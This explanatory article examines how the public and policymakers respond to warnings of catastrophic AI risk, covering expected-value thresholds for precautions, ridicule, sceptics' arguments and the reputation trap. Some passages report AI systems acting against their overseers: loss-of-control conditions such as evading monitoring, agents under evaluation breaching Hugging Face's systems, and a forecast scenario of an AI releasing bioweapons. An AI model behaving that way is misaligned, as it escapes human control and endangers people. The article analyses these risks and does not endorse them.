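# Public and policy responses to warnings about catastrophic AI risk

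## What the warnings say and how people respond to them

Warnings about catastrophic AI risk are public statements that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. For decades it was discussed mostly among researchers and on specialist internet forums. Since 2023 the heads of AI companies, prize-winning scientists and some politicians have voiced it in public, and others have mocked, disputed, exaggerated or acted on it.

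### What the warnings describe

Most of the warnings concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they describe two routes to disaster. One is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to help them cause harm, for instance by having it guide them through making a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. This does not establish that a novice with a chatbot can make a pathogen.

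The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for it. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use them that way, either because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. And it must run somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot has far less opportunity than an agent with access to a cloud-computing account. The most extreme outcome is human extinction. Some experts find this plausible, while others do not because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

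In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for loss of control. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The report reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while the panel applies the term whenever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The 2026 incident came to a halt, so it falls well short of the report's definition. The report and the panel are not fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the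 first and co-chairs the second.

### Probability and severity

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as a million deaths. Authors set different thresholds, so readers need to know which one an author used to interpret an estimate of the chance of "catastrophe". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. A tail risk is a risk of an extremely harmful outcome that is far from the expected one and usually unlikely. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability curve.

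The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk in its glossary as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and much confusion comes from conflating the two. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year has the same expected toll as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million, because 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. But the first hazard appears in every year's statistics, while the second has about a 95% chance (0.999^50) of not occurring in fifty years, so someone who dismissed it for a whole career would probably appear to have been right.

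Estimates of AI risk often cover different outcomes. Wennerberg (2026), in the blog post *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment will stop people from going about life normally, whether because of death or the side effects of a major war. The second estimate is higher and has a closer deadline, but it covers many more outcomes, so nobody can rank the two directly. Part of the dispute is whether an AI catastrophe is a tail risk at all, since at odds like these it would hardly count as one in the everyday sense of a remote risk.

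That dispute is mostly about probability. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, into separate premises, and then looked for the ones that clashed. On existential risk, they compared two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both considered human extinction unacceptable and they agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast's guests on this topic showed the same pattern of clashing forecasts and causal beliefs. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the reasons people give on air may not be the ones that motivate them. Still, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured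 discussion produced similar evidence.

### How the warnings became public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that has gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. Its concerns ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. The letter did not estimate the probability of any of these.

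Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It called for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. In a preamble that DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a post announcing the release, gave the aim as moving the subject further into the Overton window,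 the range of positions that people can hold in public without being thought extreme.

The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date or mechanism for extinction, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Readers can therefore infer little from a signature about how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

By 2026, many of the warnings were coming from inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). As of late 2026, catastrophic AI risk is on the agenda of heads of government and the UN. On 23 September, Bengio told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

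### The word "doomer"

People who give such warnings are often called "doomers", usually by critics. The word covers at least three views. Some "doomers" think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. The signatories of the 2023 statement hold this view, including the heads of several companies that build frontier AI. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, think extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. In arguments about climate change, the word can also mean a fatalist who sees no point in trying to prevent disaster, but few people take that view of AI.

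The label therefore does not show how likely a person thinks catastrophe is, which is the point most in dispute. It applies both to someone who puts the odds at 10% and to someone who puts them at 95%, even though the first is closer to a sceptic who puts them at 1%. The related shorthand "p(doom)" is more exact. It means the probability a person assigns to AI leading to an existential catastrophe, and does not imply that the catastrophe is inevitable.

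### Ridicule, dismissal and alarmist framing

Some people respond to a warning with ridicule, treating it or the person who gives it as absurd without answering the argument. At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, a reporter quoted a MIRI expert as saying that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, agreed that this "does not sound good". Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. She remarked on the reporter's delivery and ended the exchange with "Thank you for the drama." The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic". Nobody in the room asked why the expert believed that everyone would die. In the same exchange, however, Jean-Pierre said that the administration was taking AI risk very seriously and had a process under way.

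Dismissal is a decision to set a warning aside, with or without reasons, and it need not involve mockery. In September 2026, for example, President Trump said that he had no concerns about extinction from AI, as Constantin reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). Some people dismiss a warning by questioning the motives behind it. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that a much-publicised resignation from Anthropic that month was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Even if a charge like that were correct, it would affect how far to trust the speaker but would not settle whether the claim about AI is true.

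Even a firm rejection differs from ridicule if it answers the argument. LeCun's case, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, includes the premises that people will have AI assistants at least as capable as any AI that tries to manipulate them, that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances spread too quickly through the industry for anyone to keep a decisive lead. An opponent can contest each of these. Yampolskiy's premise that an existential failure allows no second chance bears directly on the second, because countermeasures tend to arrive after the first attack.

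In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a separate objection. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, he argues, someone would still need to show how they would kill every last human. Marcus finds no convincing account of this, including in the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. If the objection succeeds, it weakens the case for extinction but not for a smaller catastrophe, such as one that killed a million people.

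Critics of the warnings often mix mockery with argument. Marcus's subtitle includes the phrase "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and describes the researcher who made it as "huffing the fumes" of his former workplace, but then sets out to answer his statements directly. A practical test is to remove the insults and see whether a reason is left, and in Marcus's case one plainly is.

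Alarmist framing presents a risk as more certain, more imminent or more vivid than the evidence supports. The protest group Stop AI carries posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Hubinger, who is openly afraid of that outcome, puts its probability above 10%. The poster presents it as certain, which makes the poster alarmist even if the protesters sincerely believe it. Wennerberg still has some sympathy for them. In his view, the researchers either mention extinction like a curious fact or bury it under "dry qualifiers", while the posters at least make the point clearly.

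Exaggeration can also happen gradually. The 2023 statement ranked extinction risk among the world's priorities but did not compare its size with that of nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, was the first to overstate it, in a press release whose headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Engadget then ran the headline *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, and Bova (2023) chose the title *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*.

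A warning can address a grave subject without being alarmist. In September 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the traditional model of safeguarding AI "is unravelling", which is strong language. But its brief distinguishes what the summer's incident showed from what might happen later. It does not predict a severe loss of control, and it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

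### From warning to policy

Between a warning and any public measure lie several steps, at each of which the warning can stall:

1. Someone who knows or suspects something speaks up.
2. Colleagues, journalists and other experts judge whether the speaker deserves a hearing.
3. The public forms a view, including a view of how much the issue matters next to others.
4. Officials rank the issue against everything else that needs money, staff and time.
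5. Institutions monitor the risk and update their assessment as evidence comes in.

Real cases are less orderly. A reporter took the MIRI expert's claim to the White House before most of the public had heard of it. Monitoring bodies such as the UN panel also issue their own warnings, which start the sequence again.

Ridicule has its effect early. Researchers who expect to be laughed at have a reason to keep quiet, a difficulty that the preamble to the 2023 statement described, and listeners who have already laughed may feel no need to examine the argument. Dismissal affects how people hear a warning and, most strongly, how high a priority they give it. Dismissal by a president, who can keep a warning off the government's agenda, matters much more than dismissal by an ordinary reader.

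Alarmist framing mainly affects public opinion, and through it officials. It can win attention quickly, but if the predicted event doesn't happen, people may trust later warnings less. Repetition alone can also make a claim seem more plausible, whatever the evidence, an effect that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither public alarm nor public calm is a good guide to the size of the risk.

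Officials face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Monitoring eases the dilemma somewhat, because an office with a standing duty to watch a risk can gather evidence before anyone has to commit to a costly response, and can continue after the subject drops out of the news. Ridicule, dismissal and alarm affect such an office mainly by influencing decisions about whether to create it and keep funding it.

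## When it is reasonable to set a warning aside

Governments have to ignore many of the dangers that people warn them about, because precautions take money and effort, and some do harm. They can partly calculate how improbable a danger must be before it is reasonable to ignore it.

### The threshold

Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L, at a price of C. The precaution saves prL on average, so it is worth taking when prL is greater than C, or equivalently when

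p > C/(rL).

For example, suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. (Ten trillion dollars is a million deaths at $10 million each, a round figure close to the value that US regulators put on preventing a death.) Then rL is $1 trillion and the threshold is 0.1%. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should pay, because the expected saving is $10 billion, but someone who puts it at 0.01% should not, because the expected saving is only $100 million.

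| Change to the example | C | r | L | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 0.1% |
| The precaution costs 100 times as much | $100 billion | 10% | $10 trillion | 10% |
| It removes a tenth as much of the risk | $1 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | 1% |
| The loss is a tenth as large | $1 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 1% |
| The loss is ten times as large | $1 billion | 10% | $100 trillion | 0.01% |

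Public arguments are mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do, but the most uncertain estimate is often how much of the risk a precaution would remove. If nobody knows how to make AI systems safer, a precaution may remove almost none of the risk, and then even a very probable catastrophe does not justify taking it.

Each precaution has its own threshold, so there is no single threshold for a warning. Someone who puts the probability at 1% can consistently support the $1 billion measure in the first row and reject the $100 billion measure in the second. Asking whether a warning deserves to be taken seriously makes little sense without specifying which precautions that would involve.

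The formula leaves out several things. It compares a precaution with doing nothing, whereas a finance ministry has to compare it with other uses of the money. It treats a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion, though most people would pay extra to avoid ruin, and extinction has no agreed price. It does not show who pays and who benefits. It also treats the choice as now or never. If better evidence will arrive next year and the precaution will work just as well then, waiting can be the right decision even when p is above the threshold. If the precaution works only when people take it early, waiting can lead to large losses. The formula also assumes that the precaution is not dangerous, which is not always true.

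### Price's "big bang, low bar"

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as he notes in a 2023 preprint of the article.

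Price's argument starts from the harm each kind of error does. A false negative treats a real danger as harmless, and a false positive treats something harmless as a danger. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room doctors accept many false positives when checking for heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts accept false negatives instead, letting some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

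When one mistake would do more harm than the opposite mistake, the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof, which is why a prosecutor has to prove more than a defendant does. Price argues that setting aside a true warning about AI could lead to everyone's death, so the heavier burden falls on those who want to set it aside. He rejects the objection that this is unfair to sceptics, because he thinks anyone who objects to the asymmetry has not understood risk management.

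New risks are harder to judge because nobody has had the chance to learn from trial and error. As a rule of thumb, Price suggests that decision-makers listen to the experts, as far as they can tell who the experts are, and expect unwelcome news from them, since bringing it is their job. Price also advises decision-makers to expect people with something to lose to attack the experts' character, and to disregard those attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible.

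His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned managers of a possible catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be below freezing, Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers.

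NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers estimated the rate at about 1 in 100.

Price admits the comparison with AI is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, and there were institutions whose job was to hear them out. Nobody has designed the future AI systems that worry people, and when Price was writing, the institutions to assess such warnings did not yet exist. But the shuttle carried seven people, while an extinction would kill eight billion. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

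A per-flight risk of one in 10 million is an odd measure to apply to AI, since airlines fly about 100,000 times a day and nobody knows what counts as one "flight" of AI. But it helps to show how much precaution a risk that small would justify. If the loss is eight billion deaths, valued at $10 million each, and the probability is one in 10 million, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth up to $800 million. That would pay for a lot of research and monitoring, but it would not come close to justifying a halt to the whole industry. A risk can therefore be worth investigating at a probability far too low to justify expensive action.

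Price's chief target is a 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, which urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature*'s editors called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. Price argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain as such a dismissal requires, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley disagreed. He calls this "little short of reckless", though he does not say that the editors were wrong about AI.

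The editors have a partial defence. They mainly argued that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms, which could be true even if the risk of catastrophe is well above 0.1%. That claim needs its own evidence. But they could have made it without calling the other side fearmongers, and Price's criticism on that point seems right.

### Problems with a low bar

If a large enough loss can justify acting however small its probability, then anyone can justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You think this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In the formula, the probability threshold for acting shrinks towards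 zero as the loss, L, grows without limit.

Price calls this a reasonable point but answers that, in practice, decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the problem does not really arise for AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Counting only people alive today also limits the problem. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would justify spending only $8,000 on a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk. The mugging becomes a serious problem again if L includes everyone who might ever live, since that number has no obvious upper limit.

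Price's second answer works only if the claimed probabilities mean something, and many critics think they do not. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) mocks making up a number when a question is too complicated to think through. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that an estimate like Evan Hubinger's "10%" sounds scientific but isn't backed by data. Such estimates can also change easily in the retelling. Shendruk's article quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade" but then gives the deadline as 2030.

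Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. He says risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. They don't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above the threshold. In the $1 billion example, someone who puts the risk at 1% should make the same decision as someone who puts it at 30%. The objection is much stronger against an expensive measure with a threshold of 10%, because those two estimates would then lead to different decisions.

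If nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, nobody can know that it is below 0.1%, but that doesn't mean it is above 0.1%. People have to look at the arguments and evidence on both sides.

Price's principle is harder to apply to precautions that are themselves dangerous. If a precaution has a probability q of causing some other loss M, the threshold becomes (C + qM)/(rL). Suppose the $1 billion precaution brings a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, perhaps by delaying important medicines. That adds $10 billion to its expected cost and raises the threshold from 0.1% to 1.1%. Some precautions could themselves lead to catastrophe, as when enforcing a worldwide ban on advanced AI risks a war between nuclear powers. The "big bang, low bar" rule would then apply to the precaution too, and would not help anyone choose between the two dangers. This is a good reason to be cautious about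 drastic measures, but a much weaker reason to oppose testing models or requiring companies to report accidents.

### "It is all speculation"

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this case for years. In remarks published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who worry about AI start with a few assumptions and then build a long chain of reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risk seriously, he called most of the doom scenarios preposterous. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published two months later, opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical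 spray and sends drones after the survivors.

Long chains of assumptions are fragile. If a catastrophe requires ten independent steps and each has a 50% chance, the probability of all ten is about 0.1%, the threshold in the example. But if each step has an 80% chance, the probability is about 11%. The steps are also not independent, since an AI that can do one of them is more likely to be able to do the others. And each story describes only one way a catastrophe could happen. The drones and the chemical spray in "AI 2027" make the story more vivid but less probable, so showing that its exact sequence is far-fetched does little to rule out other routes to catastrophe.

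Pinker also argues, in a passage quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), that warnings wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be scaled up indefinitely. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, an AI could not come up with a new weapon or a flawless plan by reasoning alone.

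Alexander responds that newer models are clearly more capable than older ones at many tasks, and that nobody has a good argument for where the improvement will stop. He points out that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This record counts against the expectation that progress would stall. However, it does not answer the point about experiments, and skill at mathematics is not the same as the ability or inclination to seize power.

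Pinker and Alexander also disagree about AI's dependence on people. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that summarises both men's positions, Pinker regards AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people produce as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control of that production to AI. Their disagreement is about human behaviour, and evidence could bear on it, such as how much of the power grid or chip production companies let AI run without supervision.

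It is fair to call a warning unfalsifiable when it has no date and no intermediate steps, as with "AI will destroy us eventually." But "AI 2027" gave 2027 as its authors' single most likely year at the time of publication, with later medians, so a few uneventful years would count against the forecast. People can also test the conditions that a catastrophe would require. For example, experiments can test whether AI systems can evade monitoring, and the 2026 breach of Hugging Face provided some evidence about this.

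Sceptics' forecasts can be wrong too. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025. That miss is a reason not to trust very low estimates too much, although one miss does not discredit a whole group of forecasters, and this one concerned capabilities, not disasters.

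### "People always panic about new technology"

Most predictions of technological doom have been wrong, so scepticism is a reasonable starting point. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to it, calls this "default scepticism". Extraordinary things rarely happen, and the people he discusses predict the largest and fastest transformation in history.

Past false alarms make a new warning less likely to be right, but how much less depends on how many comparable ones there have been. If n warnings have all been wrong, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next one is right as 1/(n + 2). Fifty false alarms give 1/52, or about 2%, and it would take nearly a thousand to get below 0.1%. The rule assumes that we begin with no idea how often such warnings are right, so someone could justify a lower figure, but only with grounds for doubt beyond the history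 of false alarms.

The comparison is also weak. A fear that a new medium will corrupt the young has little in common with a fear that an AI system will help someone make a pathogen. No warning of human extinction has come true, but nobody would be around to record it if one had. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2018) argued that mistaken predictions in the past cannot justify dismissing all such worries, and that even a small probability of catastrophe can justify modest spending.

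A more recent precedent appears in the headline of an article by Michael Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. The comparison makes more sense as a complaint about the response than as a claim that the danger is imaginary, because Covid killed millions of people and the subheading is "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Someone can believe that governments handled a crisis badly and still believe that the crisis was real.

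### "The industry is hyping its own product"

The most common criticism of the warnings today is that AI companies benefit from them. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix (2026) make a detailed version of the argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describing the alarm as a moral panic, which is outrage about a supposed threat to society that far exceeds the objective harm. Such panics usually start with politicians and the press and target a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main people spreading alarm about AI are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make it.

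On this account, companies benefit from saying that a product could destroy civilisation because the claim also advertises how powerful the product is. Executives can then demand capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules to build the dangerous technology before China does. Luccioni and LaCroix also think that fear helps the companies gain influence over regulation. This is similar to the worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it is supposed to control. A large company can afford licences, audits and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, so it may welcome rules that look like a burden.

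The incentives are real, but showing that companies benefit from a warning does not show that they invented it, or that the alarm is what brought in the money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the claim that talk of extinction increases investment. Funding for generative AI did soar, to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's total. They found no evidence that warnings caused this, and they suggest a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has a stake in the question too.)

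One way to handle the conflict of interest is to consider only warnings from people who don't work for AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that many academics and other people without the executives' interests signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton left Google largely so that he could criticise the industry freely. Academics can have interests too, including funding and attention, but the hype theory does not explain their views nearly as well as it explains the executives'.

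Regulatory capture is a better argument against particular rules than against the warnings. If licensing would put small firms out of business, lawmakers can exempt them or require licences only for the largest models. Lind goes further and argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough. He sees AI as a set of tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, communications and defence, and thinks it makes more sense to regulate those uses rather than AI as a whole. He is equally sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, because most successful examples of self-regulation come from industries that could not do the public much harm.

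For support, Lind cites Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that there is "no AI exemption" from current law. But Khan also said that the government can pursue new efforts while enforcing it. Lind's approach has considerable merit for ordinary harms, but it leaves a gap for very large ones, because lawsuits and prosecutions mostly come after the damage. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent one.

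### "There will be time to intervene later"

Some sceptics accept that AI could become dangerous but expect plenty of chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the three most popular arguments against worrying about existential risk. Its best support is probably the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing a method is quick, but turning it into useful products takes longer, and reorganising businesses and institutions around those products can take decades. During that time people can see what goes wrong, fix it and decide how much control to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour making society more resilient and oppose drastic restrictions that would concentrate AI in a few hands.

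Waiting can be worthwhile because regulators may know more later, and their precautions would then remove more of the risk for the same money. But this works only if clear signs of danger appear early enough to leave time to respond before the disaster, and somebody is willing to act on them.

The timing is the hardest part to be confident about. Williams cites measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest software tasks AI can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. If a government needs two years to pass and enforce a rule, AI systems could by then handle tasks about 11 times as long at the seven-month rate, or 64 times as long if the length doubles every four months. METR has also found that Anthropic's models recently improved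 at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that performance on software tasks is not the same as influence over the world, and that hospitals and power companies will still adopt AI slowly. But some dangers do not depend on how quickly institutions adopt AI. The agents that breached Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still evaluating them, and someone who uses AI to help make a biological weapon does not need to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Early choices can also limit later ones, a point Price takes from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Once hospitals, armies and banks depend on a system, switching it off may no longer be realistic.

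Williams thinks none of the arguments for scepticism he knows of is decisive. He says they show, at most, that the most excited AI forecasters are wrong about the speed and scale of change, but not its direction. Slower change would still be very good news, because it would make later precautions more likely to work.

### What a dismissal must show

Anyone dismissing a warning has to argue against a specific precaution. It is enough to show that the probability of catastrophe is below the threshold that would justify the precaution, that the precaution would remove too little of the risk, that its cost and side effects are too great, or that it would be no less effective later. Showing that some people giving the warning are rich, strange or rude, or that one of their stories is silly, does not justify dismissing it.

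Anyone who dismisses a warning because the risk is improbable must also allow for the chance that their own reasoning is wrong. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk at one in a million and is 95% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, the sceptic would put the risk at 10%. The overall probability is then about 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. That is five times the 0.1% threshold for the $1 billion precaution, so the sceptic would have to be more than 99% sure of the argument to reject that precaution on grounds of probability alone. Being 95% sure is enough to reject the $100 billion precaution, which has a threshold of 10%.

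## How ridicule changes what experts say and study

Checking a warning, or the case against it, requires experts who are willing to study the question and report what they find. Ridicule can reduce their number. When people treat a topic as absurd, researchers expect to lose standing if they work on it or discuss it in public, so fewer of them do. Outsiders then take the silence as a sign that there is nothing to worry about, and find the topic even more absurd.

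Outsiders can draw the wrong conclusion when worried experts keep quiet. In a hypothetical field of 100 experts, 40 would privately worry about a danger if it were real, and 10 would worry if it were not. If everyone speaks freely, hearing from 40 worried experts is strong evidence of danger. But if nine in ten of the worried experts keep quiet, a real danger leads to only four public warnings. An observer who assumes that worried experts speak up would expect ten warnings even if there were no danger, and so would be falsely reassured by hearing only four.

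### The reputation trap

*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) describes a reputation trap, in which a question looks so disreputable that experts avoid it. Anyone who approaches it with an open mind risks their own reputation, so nobody examines it properly.

His main example is cold fusion. Nuclear fusion normally needs temperatures like those inside the sun. On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved it on a tabletop by passing a current through heavy water between metal electrodes, one of them palladium. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed. Within months, most scientists regarded the claim as disreputable as well as false.

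In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) describe what happened next. They are openly partisan, and two of them belong to a team with US government funding to study cold fusion. But one of their main sources, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, had friends on both sides. Goodstein wrote in 1994 that refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, so the work didn't get the criticism science depends on. Researchers in the field felt besieged and went easy on one another, and crackpots flourished. Excluding the field lowered its quality, which made the exclusion seem justified.

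Price thinks circular reasoning keeps a field in the trap. Scientists ignore new reports of successful experiments because they "know" that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because attempts to reproduce it failed in 1989. But a failed replication can only justify a provisional rejection, and new results should reopen the question.

The bad reputation also spreads to outsiders who take the subject seriously. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* asked Rob Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri, to inspect a cold fusion laboratory in Israel. Duncan had assumed that cold fusion was debunked long ago, but he left thinking that the laboratory's unexplained heat was real. Afterwards a prominent professor contacted him angrily, refused to go through the data with him and spoke of "you charlatans".

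A null result from Google did more for the reputation of cold fusion research than decades of positive results from researchers whose own reputations had already suffered for working on it. From 2015 Google paid about 30 researchers to look for cold fusion. They found no evidence of it, but argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the question deserved more study. The European Union then gave two research groups nearly €10 million between them, and the official description of one project mentioned Google's involvement. The US Department of Energy's agency for early-stage research followed with about $10 million for eight projects. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory, who recalled that others had considered the subject a "career ender", also credited the Google paper with improving the field's standing.

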